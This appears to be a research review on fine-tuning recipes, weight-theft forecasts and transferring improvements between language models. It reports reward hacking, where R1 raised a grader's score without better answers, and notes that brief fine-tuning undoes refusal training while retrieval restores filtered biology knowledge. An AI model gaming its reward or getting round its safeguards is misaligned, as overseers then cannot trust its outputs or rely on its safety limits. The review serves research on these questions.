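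By October 2027 DeepCent is only two months behind OpenBrain, but measured in ordinary research progress it is further behind than when it started. In June the scenario already has OpenBrain's overall progress running at about five times the normal rate, and two months at that pace is worth about ten months of ordinary progress. The result is similar in the case where both sides use the stolen model.

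Dean wrote *Security Forecast* to accompany the scenario, using RAND's five security levels. At level 3 a company can probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, and at level 5 it has a plausible chance against the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. Dean expected leading American companies to protect their weights at about level 3 during 2026 and to reach level 5 only near the end of 2027, with government help. Dean expected protection for methods to lag protection for weights. The two Mythos incidents in the spring of 2026, which are not known to have exposed any weights, are loosely consistent with this forecast.

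AI 2027 places the theft in February 2027, so only its forecasts for earlier dates can be checked. The forecasters' own *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) was the first check. It found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace and that AI had sped up research less than they expected. It cites a survey of Anthropic's technical staff, whose median estimate was that AI doubled their coding speed. The forecasters think this implies much less than a doubling for research as a whole, because researchers still have to wait for computation. This is evidence against the large speed-ups on which the case for stealing weights depends, at least for models of early 2026.

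The leading American companies were also closer together than in the scenario, within two months of each other instead of three to nine. A thief could therefore target whichever of them had the weakest security.

The forecast did better in later checks. *AI 2027 tracker one year of predictions vs reality* (2026), an independent scorecard, rated 27 of 53 predictions as confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track. Most predicted capabilities were behind schedule, but hacking ability was about a year early. The scenario gave Agent-2 this level of hacking skill in early 2027, and Claude Mythos Preview had it by April 2026. Models with this skill could help thieves break in, though companies can use the same models to find their own weak points first.

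By August 2026, the forecasters had raised their estimate of the pace to between 70% and 90%, in *Q2.5 2026 timelines update uplift and revenue* (2026). If the whole story had run at that pace since its publication, the theft of a model like Agent-2 would fall between about May and November 2027. State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) also includes a theft among its nine forecasts for the coming year, in which an AI-led cyberattack steals a closed model's complete weights.

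## How much can a small fine-tuning recipe improve a model?

Someone with a good fine-tuning recipe can apply it to an open-weight model, so they don't need secret weights. In several experiments since 2025, training on about a thousand worked solutions, or repeatedly on a single maths problem, roughly doubled a model's score on competition mathematics. These are large gains from little data, but nearly all the evidence comes from mathematics and code, and much of it from one family of models.

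### Two ways to fine-tune

Supervised fine-tuning uses the same next-token procedure as pretraining, but on questions paired with worked solutions that somebody has chosen. The training program adjusts the weights to reduce a quantity called the loss:

loss = −(log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*ₙ)

Here *p*₁ is the probability the model gave to the solution's first token, *p*₂ to its second, and so on.

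Reinforcement learning with checked answers needs only the questions and their final answers. The model writes several attempts at a question, and a program gives each attempt a reward of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The program then works out each attempt's advantage, which is how much better it did than the others:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

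Training makes the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those in attempts with a negative advantage less likely. The updated model then makes new attempts. This version of the method, called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), also limits how much each update can change the model.

Suppose a toy model answers each problem either by working through it, which always gives the right answer, or by guessing, which always gives a wrong one. A single weight *w* sets the probability *p* that the model works through the problem, with *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*w*)). At the start, *w* is −1.10, so *p* is 25%.

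With supervised fine-tuning on one worked solution, log *p* rises at a rate of 1 − *p*, or 0.75, as *w* increases. With a step size of 1, the update raises *w* by 0.75 to −0.35, and the probability of working through the problem rises to 41%.

With reinforcement learning, suppose the model makes four attempts and works through the problem in one of them. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. The successful attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each guess has −0.58. Raising *w* makes working more likely (a rate of 0.75) and guessing less likely (a rate of −0.25), so the average update is:

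(1.73 × 0.75 + 3 × (−0.58) × (−0.25)) / 4 = 0.43

That takes *w* to −0.67 and the probability to 34%. If all four attempts had failed, every reward would have equalled the average and *w* would not have changed. This kind of reinforcement learning therefore needs a model that already succeeds sometimes, whereas training on a worked solution can make a model more likely to write something it would almost never have written before.

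### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the best-known example of a large gain from checked answers alone. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes it alongside the finished R1 model. The team started with the base version of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights, and gave it no worked solutions. In each training step, the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions in mathematics, programming, science or logic, for a total of 5.3 million attempts over 10,400 steps. The paper lists about 80,000 such questions, but its figures for steps and passes through the data imply about 208,000.

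During training, the model's score on AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American mathematics competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The score was 86.7% when the team took the model's most common answer over several attempts. The model's answers grew much longer during training, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as frequent.

Part of the rise came suddenly at step 8,200, when the team doubled the maximum answer length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens. Both the score and the length of the answers jumped. This happened within one training run, not between finished systems, but it came from changing one number in the recipe.

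The run used 512 GPUs for about 198 hours, which would cost $202,000 at a rental price of $2 per GPU hour. It took about 3.6% as much GPU time as DeepSeek spent on V3. The cost estimate leaves out salaries and the team's preparatory experiments on a smaller model. Most hobbyists couldn't afford this, but it is a modest sum for a company or government that has already downloaded a strong base model.

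### A thousand worked solutions

Supervised fine-tuning can be far cheaper. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 32 billion weights, on 1,000 questions with worked solutions. Training took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs, or about seven GPU hours, which would cost about $14 at DeepSeek's assumed price.

"s1: Simple test-time scaling" also describes budget forcing, a technique used when running the model. Whenever the model tried to stop thinking too early, a program deleted the stop signal and added the word "Wait", which often made the model check its work and correct a mistake.

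*LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned the same Qwen model on 817 problems. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in both projects. MATH500 is a set of 500 competition problems, and GPQA is the set of graduate-level science questions that Moonshot AI used to compare its models.

| | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, as reported by Muennighoff and colleagues | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
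| After s1 training | 50.0 | 92.6 | 56.6 |
| After s1 training, with budget forcing | 56.7 | 93.0 | 59.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, as reported by Ye and colleagues | 16.5 | 79.4 | 48.0 |
| After LIMO training | 57.1 | 94.8 | 66.7 |

The two teams report different starting scores for the same model on the same 30 AIME problems. Ye and colleagues averaged 16 attempts with some randomness in the model's choice of words, while Muennighoff and colleagues scored a single attempt without randomness. LIMO's gain would shrink from about 41 points to about 30 if measured from the higher starting score. With only 30 problems, one lucky answer adds more than three points, and s1's gain before budget forcing amounts to seven more correct answers.

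Both datasets took more work to make than their size suggests. Muennighoff and colleagues collected 59,029 questions and had Google's Gemini Flash Thinking reasoning model write a solution to each. They then removed badly formatted questions and ones that Qwen models could already solve, and picked a thousand across 50 subjects, favouring those with long solutions. Training on a thousand examples picked at random gave only 36.7% on AIME, compared with 50.0% for s1, which was trained on the selected thousand. Training on all 59,000 took 394 GPU hours and gave 53.3%, which is not clearly different from s1's score on such a small test.

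Ye and colleagues started with tens of millions of problems and kept those that strong reasoning models often failed to solve. The solutions to these problems came from people and from several models, including DeepSeek-R1. Both recipes therefore depend on earlier, much more expensive training of other models, and someone who copies the finished dataset benefits from that work without paying for it.

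An automatic grader judged only 53.6% of the s1 solutions correct. Muennighoff and colleagues kept the incorrect ones to teach the process of reasoning, which seems to have done little harm. In *Data Recipes for Reasoning Models*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2026) ran more than a thousand experiments on similar datasets and found that filtering out bad answers gave no significant improvement.

A recipe's effect also depends heavily on the base model, so a recipient with an unsuitable one would gain very little from the dataset. Ye and colleagues applied the same 817 examples to Qwen1.5-32B, an older model of the same size and design but with less mathematics and code in its pretraining. The fine-tuned model scored 10.0% on AIME and 60.4% on MATH500.

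Small fine-tuning datasets get a large part of the gain at very low cost, but the best results still come from large ones. Guha and colleagues compared datasets of different sizes on a Qwen model with 7 billion weights, and their own dataset of 1.2 million examples did much better than either LIMO or a revised version of s1. Training on it raised the model's score on the 2025 AIME from 8.0% to 53.3%.

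### One problem, two million attempts

Reinforcement learning can work with even less data. *LIMR* (2025) reports that training on 1,389 carefully selected problems matched or beat training on the full set of 8,523. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) used only one problem in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*.

The main model tested was Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model Alibaba had already specialised in mathematics. Training on the best single problem raised the model's MATH500 score from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same score it reached after training on a set of 1,209 problems that included that one. Its average over six mathematics tests rose from 17.6% to 35.7%.

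The training data was a single problem, but the model attempted it about two million times. Each batch contained 128 copies of the problem, and the model attempted each copy eight times, which made 1,024 attempts per step over about 2,000 steps.

One of the problems that worked well for training asks for the speed of the wind on a sail, given the pressure. Before training, the model could already do almost all of it and usually missed the expected answer only at the last step, a cube root. The expected answer was slightly off, at 12.8 instead of 12.7. The model was getting this problem right nearly every time before step 100, but its scores on other problems kept rising for more than a thousand steps. Late in training, its reasoning on the sail problem turned into multilingual gibberish, but its solutions to the test problems stayed readable.

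Much of what the model learned seems to have been how to finish an answer properly. In one example, the untrained model repeated a stray word and never gave a final answer, which the test counts as a failure. Wang and colleagues also tried training with no reward for correct answers, only a term that encourages variety in the model's output. This raised the MATH500 score to 63.4%, a gain of 27 points, compared with roughly 38 from training on the best problem. They concluded that for some problems the gain may come mainly from fixing the format, though the sail problem gave a clear improvement beyond that.

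Problems were much less useful when the model could almost never produce the answer recorded in the dataset, as expected from the toy calculation. One very hard problem added 9 points and one whose recorded answer was wrong added 18, while most of the others added around 30 or more.

### What 13 numbers can carry

Morris and colleagues took the same idea to an extreme by training an add-on of only 26 bytes. Ordinary low-rank adaptation (LoRA) can't make one nearly that small, because even its thinnest grids must be as long as the sides of the weight grids they correct.

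Morris and colleagues avoid this by reusing patterns that are already in the weights. Their method, TinyLoRA, changes each grid *W* as follows:

*W′* = *W* + *U*Σ(*v*₁*P*₁ + *v*₂*P*₂ + … )*V*ᵀ

*U*, Σ and *V* come from a standard mathematical procedure that breaks *W* into patterns and ranks them by strength. TinyLoRA keeps only the strongest two. The *P*s are small grids of fixed random numbers. Training adjusts only the *v*s, and every weight grid in the model can share the same few *v*s. Someone with the base model can recompute *U*, Σ and *V* and recreate the *P*s from the same random seed, so the only new information to pass on is the list of *v*s.

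Thirteen such numbers take up as much space as about 26 letters of text, less than a single maths problem, so the add-on can't contain a body of new facts or methods. It can only adjust how the model uses the ones it already has.

This also explains why the training method matters. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce every token of a worked solution, including wording that has no bearing on whether the answer is correct. Reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 or 0 provides at most one bit of information per attempt, but that bit is about whether the answer is correct. With 13 trainable parameters, the Qwen model scored 83% on the GSM8K school math problems after supervised fine-tuning and 91% after reinforcement learning. With 120 parameters, it scored 84% after supervised fine-tuning and 95% after reinforcement learning.

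Harder problems needed more than 13 numbers. On Minerva, which includes undergraduate-level science and mathematics, 13 numbers raised the score only from 25.7% to 27.1%. With 196 numbers it reached 37.1%, close to the 38.6% from retraining all 7.6 billion weights. As in the one-problem experiment, producing the small file took a lot of training. The GSM8K run made three passes through 7,500 problems with four attempts at each, or about 90,000 attempts in total.

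Morris and colleagues also found that larger models needed fewer adjustable numbers to get most of the benefit. They suggest that models with trillions of weights might be trainable for many tasks by adjusting only a handful of numbers. If so, the smallest files could change the most capable open-weight models the most, but the largest model they tested had only about 8 billion weights.

### How much pretraining is the gain worth?

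Scores on different tests are hard to compare, and so are improvements from different methods. In 2023 Tom Davidson and colleagues proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. It is the factor by which a model's training computation would have to increase to get the same improvement without the method. They estimated that most of the methods they surveyed, which included prompting and tool use as well as fine-tuning, had a gain of more than five.

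The results in Morris and colleagues' paper allow a rough conversion. Before any extra training, Qwen models with 3.1 and 7.6 billion weights averaged 32.7% and 40.3% on six mathematics tests. If both saw the same amount of text in pretraining, the larger one took about 2.47 times as much computation, and that bought 7.6 points. An add-on with 252 numbers, a file of about 500 bytes, raised the smaller model's average to 45.0%, a gain of 12.3 points. If each further multiplication by 2.47 would add another 7.6 points, then:

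compute-equivalent gain = 2.47^(12.3 / 7.6) ≈ 4.3

On these tests, 500 bytes were worth about as much as making the pretraining run four times as large.

The answer depends heavily on the choice of test, though. On GSM8K alone, the same calculation gives a factor of about 2. On AIME 2024 it gives more than 4,000, because the larger model scored only 1.2 points higher than the smaller one before training (3.3% against 2.1%), while the add-on raised the score by 11.2 points. That figure isn't credible. It mostly reflects that neither model could do AIME problems without being trained to reason at length, so a bigger pretraining run would have been a very inefficient way to raise the score. On a test where fine-tuning doesn't help, the factor is 1. A compute-equivalent gain measured on mathematics therefore doesn't show how much more capable a model has become in general.

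### Better at mathematics, but at what else?

The gains can be uneven, as they were for the finished R1-Zero model. The table uses Guo and colleagues' scores to compare R1-Zero with the ordinary chat version of DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek made from the same base model.

| Test | V3 | R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 39.2 | 77.9 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 59.1 | 75.8 |
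| LiveCodeBench (competition programming) | 36.2 | 50.0 |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 88.5 | 88.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 42.0 | 43.2 |
| Aider-Polyglot (editing code) | 49.6 | 12.2 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions about format) | 86.1 | 46.6 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (open-ended requests) | 70.0 | 24.7 |

R1-Zero was much better than V3 at multi-step problems with definite answers, including science questions. It was no better at fixing real software, and far worse at doing what a user asked. V3 had been taught to follow instructions and R1-Zero had not, so the low scores don't mean that training destroyed these abilities. DeepSeek closed most of the gap in the finished R1, but that took about 800,000 worked examples and more reinforcement learning, which cost roughly another $92,000.

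This pattern arises partly because a program can check a number or run a piece of code but can't reliably grade an essay. When Guo and colleagues used a second model to score helpfulness, R1 eventually learned to raise the score without giving better answers, and it got worse at programming, so they limited that part of the training to a few hundred steps. Until someone finds a dependable way to score open-ended work, recipes of this kind will mostly improve performance on tasks that a program can check.

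Fine-tuning on one subject can somewhat improve a model's scores in others. LIMO's training problems were all mathematics, yet the GPQA score rose by almost 19 points. In the one-problem experiment, training on a geometry problem raised the small Qwen model's score on the easier half of ARC, a set of school science questions, from 48.0% to 55.8%, but on the harder half only from 30.2% to 33.4%. Guha and colleagues saw no such gain on the multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions from many fields. Training on their 1.2 million mathematics, code and science examples more than doubled the model's average over 12 tests, but its score on this exam fell from 12.7% to 10.2%.

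All the headline results except R1-Zero's come from Qwen models, and other models gained less from the same methods. When Wang and colleagues trained a Llama model with 3 billion weights on the sail problem alone, its MATH500 score rose from 40.8% to 45.8%. Training on all 1,209 problems did no better. Morris and colleagues found that Llama needed roughly ten times as many adjustable numbers as Qwen to perform similarly, and that it barely improved with fewer than five. They mention evidence that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining. If so, some of its gain would come from recall, and the results would overstate how much a recipe can improve a model that hadn't seen such problems. Researchers also disagree about whether fine-tuning ever adds an ability that the base model lacked.

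A recipe also adds less to a model that has already had this kind of training. When Wang and colleagues used the sail problem to train a small model that DeepSeek had already taught to reason at length, its average over six tests rose by 6.9 points, compared with 17.8 for a Qwen mathematics model that had not learned to reason that way. Developers of open-weight models now do a lot of reinforcement learning before release, as the K2-Horizon team did, so a 2025 recipe will probably improve a 2026 model by less than the original papers report.

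## Does fine-tuning add new abilities or bring out existing ones?

A model that scores 10% before fine-tuning and 50% afterwards may have learned something new, or it may already have had the ability but rarely used it. If fine-tuning only brings out abilities from pretraining, a recipe does little for someone with a weak base model, but if it can add new ones, a good enough recipe could improve almost any model.

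Reinforcement learning can create new abilities in some settings. For example, programs have learned to play Go better than any human by starting from scratch and playing against themselves. The dispute is over whether the fairly short runs used on language models also create new abilities.

### The view in 2023

In *LIMA* (2023), Chunting Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the largest LLaMA model on 1,000 carefully chosen question-and-answer pairs. Human judges rated its answers as good as GPT-4's or better in 43% of cases. The team concluded that a model learns almost all its knowledge in pretraining, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it how to style its answers.

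Gudibande and colleagues came to a similar view the same year in a study of models trained to imitate ChatGPT. Training a model on more ChatGPT answers did little to improve its abilities, except on tasks those answers covered heavily. Starting from a larger base model helped much more.

Both studies predate the models that reason at length. The big gains in mathematics that followed looked like new abilities, and researchers needed a way to tell whether they were new or whether the models were using existing abilities more often.

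### One attempt or 256

One way to test this is to give the model many attempts at each problem. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of *k* attempts is correct, so pass@1 is the ordinary score. At large *k*, it measures how many problems a model can solve at all, even if rarely. A fine-tuned model that has gained new abilities should beat its base model at large *k* as well as at *k* = 1.

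Suppose a test has only two problems. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

The table shows an invented model before and after reinforcement learning.

| | Base model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Problem A, chance per attempt | 10% | 80% |
| Problem B, chance per attempt | 2% | 0% |
| pass@1 | 6% | 40% |
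| pass@256 | 99.7% | 50% |

The trained model does far better with one attempt, but the base model overtakes it at 14 attempts because the base model still occasionally solves problem B. Training can easily remove this ability. If the model makes eight attempts at problem B in each training step, all eight fail 85% of the time, and when they do, problem B has no effect on the update. Meanwhile, training keeps strengthening whatever works on problem A.

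*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on those problems and 821 others. The table gives the percentage solved.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
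|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Training nearly tripled the ordinary score on new problems, but the trained model could solve slightly fewer of them in 256 attempts than it could before. Most of the benefit came early. Between steps 150 and 450, the ordinary score rose by 16 points on the training problems but only 3 on the new ones. Six different reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results.

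With hundreds of attempts, a model might reach the right answer by luck, especially on AIME, where every answer is a whole number below 1,000. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's reasoning on the hardest problems it had solved. They found at least one soundly reasoned solution for 24 of 25 GSM8K school problems and five of six AIME problems. The pattern also held in programming, where a program must pass a set of tests and guessing rarely works.

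Later experiments also suggest that reinforcement learning brings out existing abilities. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised the pass@1 of Qwen3-14B by 2.1 percentage points and lowered its pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 GSM8K problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The untrained model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each.

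Yue and colleagues found one clear exception: distillation, or training on the outputs of a stronger model, raised a Qwen maths model's score at every *k* they tried. They attribute this to ways of reasoning in the stronger model's solutions that the weaker model did not have. The s1 and LIMO datasets also contain solutions from stronger models, so fine-tuning on them may add abilities that reinforcement learning on the same problems would not.

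### Rewards at random

If training mostly brings out existing habits, it might work even when the rewards carry no information. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Spurious Rewards* by varying only the reward rule used to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which scored 49.4% on MATH500 before training.

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH500 (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
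| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing (rewards assigned by coin toss) | 21.4 |
| Putting any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Rewarding answers at random produced almost three-quarters of the gain that came from rewarding correct ones. But Llama models and OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, mostly stayed level or got worse when the rewards were random or wrong.

Random rewards can have an effect because GRPO limits how far one update can move a token's probability. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the probability can rise or fall by at most 20% of its current value. A token at 50% can move between 40% and 60%, and random pushes up and down roughly cancel out. For a token at 85%, the upper limit would be 102%, which is impossible, so the limit blocks only downward pushes. Over many updates, this makes likely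 tokens even more likely.

Training with random rewards therefore strengthens what a model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons by writing Python code, though it can't run the code. Shao and colleagues found that it did this in 65% of its answers before training and in over 90% afterwards. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without it. If those two rates had stayed fixed, using code every time would have raised the score to 60.9%. That increase would account for a little over half of the gain from random rewards, so something else must explain the rest.

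### Leaked test questions

Memorization may explain part of the rest. Wu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH500 question and had it continue the text. It reproduced the missing part exactly for 54.6% of the questions and correctly answered 53.6% without having seen the whole question. The figures for Llama 3.1 8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer test, Qwen completed none of the questions. The MATH500 questions had evidently been in Qwen's pretraining data.

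Older AIME problems had leaked too. The same model completed 20% of the 2024 problems and none of the 2025 ones. Shao and colleagues' results fit this. On AIME 2025, which is newer than the models they tested, the weak and misleading rewards changed the score by −0.4 to 4.5 points, and correct rewards were clearly better.

Wu and colleagues then wrote a program that randomly generates long arithmetic problems no model could have seen. On these, only correct rewards gave steady improvement. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) puts more weight on another effect of random rewards, which is that they make a model's output less varied. Its training problems were probably new to Qwen2.5-Math, but the model could still have seen the test questions.

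The leaks weaken several of the main results for small recipes, including the one-problem experiment, which relied largely on MATH500. They also weaken the argument from pass@k, because a base model with 256 attempts may recall a leaked answer instead of working it out. But Yue and colleagues saw the same pass@k pattern in a Llama model, which shows much less sign of having memorised the questions, so leaks are unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

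### Evidence that training can add abilities

The arithmetic experiment also gives some support to the view that fine-tuning adds new abilities. After training with correct rewards, Qwen's answers were better than the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Sixteen attempts is not many, though, and Llama did not achieve the same result.

Ordinary reinforcement learning makes no progress on problems where every attempt fails. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) got around this by using solutions from a stronger model. They gave each model 256 attempts at every training problem and picked about 20 that it solved very rarely or not at all. The stronger model wrote solutions to these, and the team fine-tuned each model on them before running ordinary reinforcement learning. They repeated this cycle three times.

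Across five models, this raised the average pass@256 by 9.8 points, while reinforcement learning without the teacher lowered it by 0.5. Of 538 cases where a base model failed all 256 attempts at a test problem, the trained models solved 226. They also failed 38 problems that the base models had solved, which gives some idea of how much of the gain is due to chance.

Some of the starting scores in this experiment are suspiciously low. Cai and colleagues report that Qwen3-8B solved 20.3% of MATH500 at the first attempt, while another team measured 76.8% for the base version of that model. Many answers may have been cut off or badly formatted, in which case the model already had some of the "new" abilities and training only improved how it presented its answers. Results without a teacher also varied widely, although the average loss was small. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-8B's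 pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 12.2% to 36.7%, but cut Llama's on MATH500 from 73.6% to 55.4%.

A cleaner test uses Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) describes an experiment that left the pattern A/B + C and all its longer versions out of the training puzzles. A small Qwen model learned to use the pattern anyway, first in three-number puzzles and then in four-number ones. The base model could write such expressions but very rarely used them on puzzles that needed them, even with 512 times as many attempts as were used in training. The trained model had apparently combined skills it already had into a new one. It is still unclear whether reinforcement learning can teach a completely new skill, according to *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026).

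The order of training may also matter. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning applied directly to a partly pretrained model raised both pass@1 and pass@32. But base models sometimes overtake RL-trained ones only with more attempts, so 32 may be too few to show whether reinforcement learning added new abilities.

Longer training may also add new abilities. In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles. They reported that it solved some problems that the starting model failed however many attempts it had. Cai and colleagues cite this as evidence that long, carefully controlled runs can expand what a model can do. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* likewise found a modest real gain in reasoning from sustained training,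 on top of a much larger gain from better formatting. In the experiment above, Yue and colleagues stopped at 450 steps, compared with 10,400 for DeepSeek's R1-Zero, and left open whether more training would change the result.

Even if training only makes a model more reliable, the practical effect can be large. Someone who can check answers automatically can give a base model 256 attempts and keep the one that works. Most people can't do that and need the first answer to be right. Reliability also compounds over long tasks. If a model's success rate on each step rises from 80% to 95%, its chance of finishing a ten-step task rises from about 11% to 60%, which would look like a new ability to its user.

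Short training runs with right-or-wrong rewards seem mostly to make existing skills more dependable. Training on a stronger model's solutions can add new ways of reasoning, and longer runs with right-or-wrong rewards can probably combine old skills into new ones. According to NVIDIA's *Llama-Nemotron* (2025), a strong teacher's solutions were very effective at adding reasoning to smaller models, but surpassing the teacher took large-scale reinforcement learning. A small fine-tuning recipe is therefore a good way to catch up with stronger models, but is much less likely to surpass the best ones. However, all the pass@k experiments used models with at most 32 billion weights, so they are weak evidence about what the leading companies can do with far larger models and longer training.

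### Does better mathematics spread to other fields?

A fine-tuning recipe that brings out a general habit of careful reasoning should help in many subjects. Earlier studies mostly found that supervised fine-tuning on mathematics helped little in other subjects. Ren, Wang and colleagues showed in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (April 2026) that how much it helps depends on how long the training lasts, how good the data is and how strong the base model is.

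Ren and colleagues had a larger Qwen model write long solutions to about 20,000 maths problems, kept only the correct ones, and trained several base models on them. After one pass through the data, Qwen3-14B was much better at mathematics but had gained little in science and programming, and it had got worse at following instructions. This matched the earlier studies. But when they continued for eight passes, the scores that had fallen rose above their starting level.

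The length of the model's answers moved in the opposite direction. Early in training, the model wrote very long answers and kept exploring dead ends, as if it had learned the style of careful reasoning but not the substance. Later, its answers became shorter and more accurate. Anyone who tested it during the dip would have concluded that the recipe didn't generalise.

When the number of training steps was fixed, repeating a small set of examples helped more than training once on a larger set. Eight passes through 2,500 examples gave a score of 59.9% on the GPQA science questions, compared with 46.8% for one pass through 20,000 examples.

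The table compares Qwen3-14B's scores after training on three datasets of about 20,000 examples each. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of the MMLU exam.

| Test | Before | Long maths solutions | Countdown solutions | Short human-written maths solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 14.7 | 66.0 | 41.7 | 14.0 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 37.5 | 55.1 | 43.8 | 20.4 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 44.1 | 63.3 | 53.0 | 38.4 |
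| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 61.8 | 74.4 | 65.4 | 59.0 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 64.2 | 68.9 | 61.3 | 52.8 |

The Countdown results are the most informative because the game involves only simple arithmetic. Its solutions can't have taught the model any chemistry or biology, yet the science score rose by nine points. The model must already have had the knowledge and learned to use it better, by trying an approach, checking it and going back when it failed. The human-written solutions were short and often skipped steps, and training on them made the model worse on every test in the table.

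The same data did much less for weaker models. Qwen3-14B improved in all areas, the versions with 8 and 4 billion weights improved less, and the version with 1.7 billion gained almost nothing or got worse, even in mathematics. Size isn't the only factor, since InternLM2.5-20B, which is larger but weaker than Qwen3-14B, gained less than one point on MATH500 from the Countdown solutions, while Qwen3-14B gained almost 14.

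A recipe of this kind therefore widens the gap between strong and weak base models. If such a recipe leaked, people who already had a strong model would be best placed to benefit, and for most of them that model would be a recent open-weight one.

The habit of persisting with a problem also carried over to harmful requests. After training on the long maths solutions, models more often reasoned their way to answering, for example by concluding that the request was for educational purposes. Training on the same problems without the long reasoning harmed safety much less.

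### When the knowledge is missing

The Countdown recipe worked in science because the facts were already in the weights. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) studied models that lacked certain facts. They removed documents about potentially dangerous biology from the training text, then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. The models knew much less about that subject but were just as good at others.

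The team then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning, but the filtered models resisted this through 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of text on the subject. Developers more often leave the knowledge in and train the model not to use it. A few hundred steps of fine-tuning or fewer have usually been enough to undo that training. By comparison, a thousand worked solutions can be enough to bring out long reasoning in a model that already has the underlying ability.

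Adding missing knowledge still takes far less computing power than training a new model. O'Brien and colleagues say the 300 million tokens, about 0.05% of what they used for pretraining, aren't a large amount. They expect good text on the subject to be harder to get than computing power. Their models were fairly weak, though, and they tested knowledge mainly with multiple-choice questions.

Developers may be able to make filtered-out knowledge even harder to restore through fine-tuning. In a small experiment with medical knowledge, Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered the training text and also trained the model, during pretraining, to be bad at predicting text on the subject. Fine-tuning it to match a model trained on unfiltered text then took more than 20 times as much text as after filtering alone.

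Neither method gives much protection if the model can look things up. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models answered questions about the missing subject well when the prompt included a passage with the answer. A model that reasons well but lacks the facts may need only a search tool that can find them.

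## Can an improvement be moved from one model to another?

A developer can move an improvement from one model to another by copying the weight changes, by repeating the training on the other model, or by distillation, which means training the other model on the improved model's answers. Copying weight changes needs no training but usually works only between closely related models. Repeating the training works on any model the developer can train, though the gain may be smaller. Distillation doesn't require access to the improved model's weights.

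### Adding the difference

Subtracting a model's original weights from its fine-tuned ones leaves only the changes, which anyone can then add to another model:

new weights = target weights + fine-tuned weights − original weights

Suppose fine-tuning changes one weight from 0.50 to 0.53, a difference of 0.03. If the same weight in the target model is 0.46, adding the difference makes it 0.49. A program repeats this for every weight. A LoRA file stores differences of this kind in compressed form.

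Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, called the difference between a fine-tuned model's weights and the original model's weights a task vector, and showed that it could be subtracted as well as added. They fine-tuned GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to write toxic comments, then subtracted the task vector from the original model. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%. Adding the task vectors for two image-recognition tasks to one model kept, on average, 98.9% of the accuracy of two separately fine-tuned models. The team also searched 427 of other people's models on Hugging Face for task vectors that would improve text classifiers it had already fine-tuned, but the best ones raised the average score only from 78.1 to 78.6.

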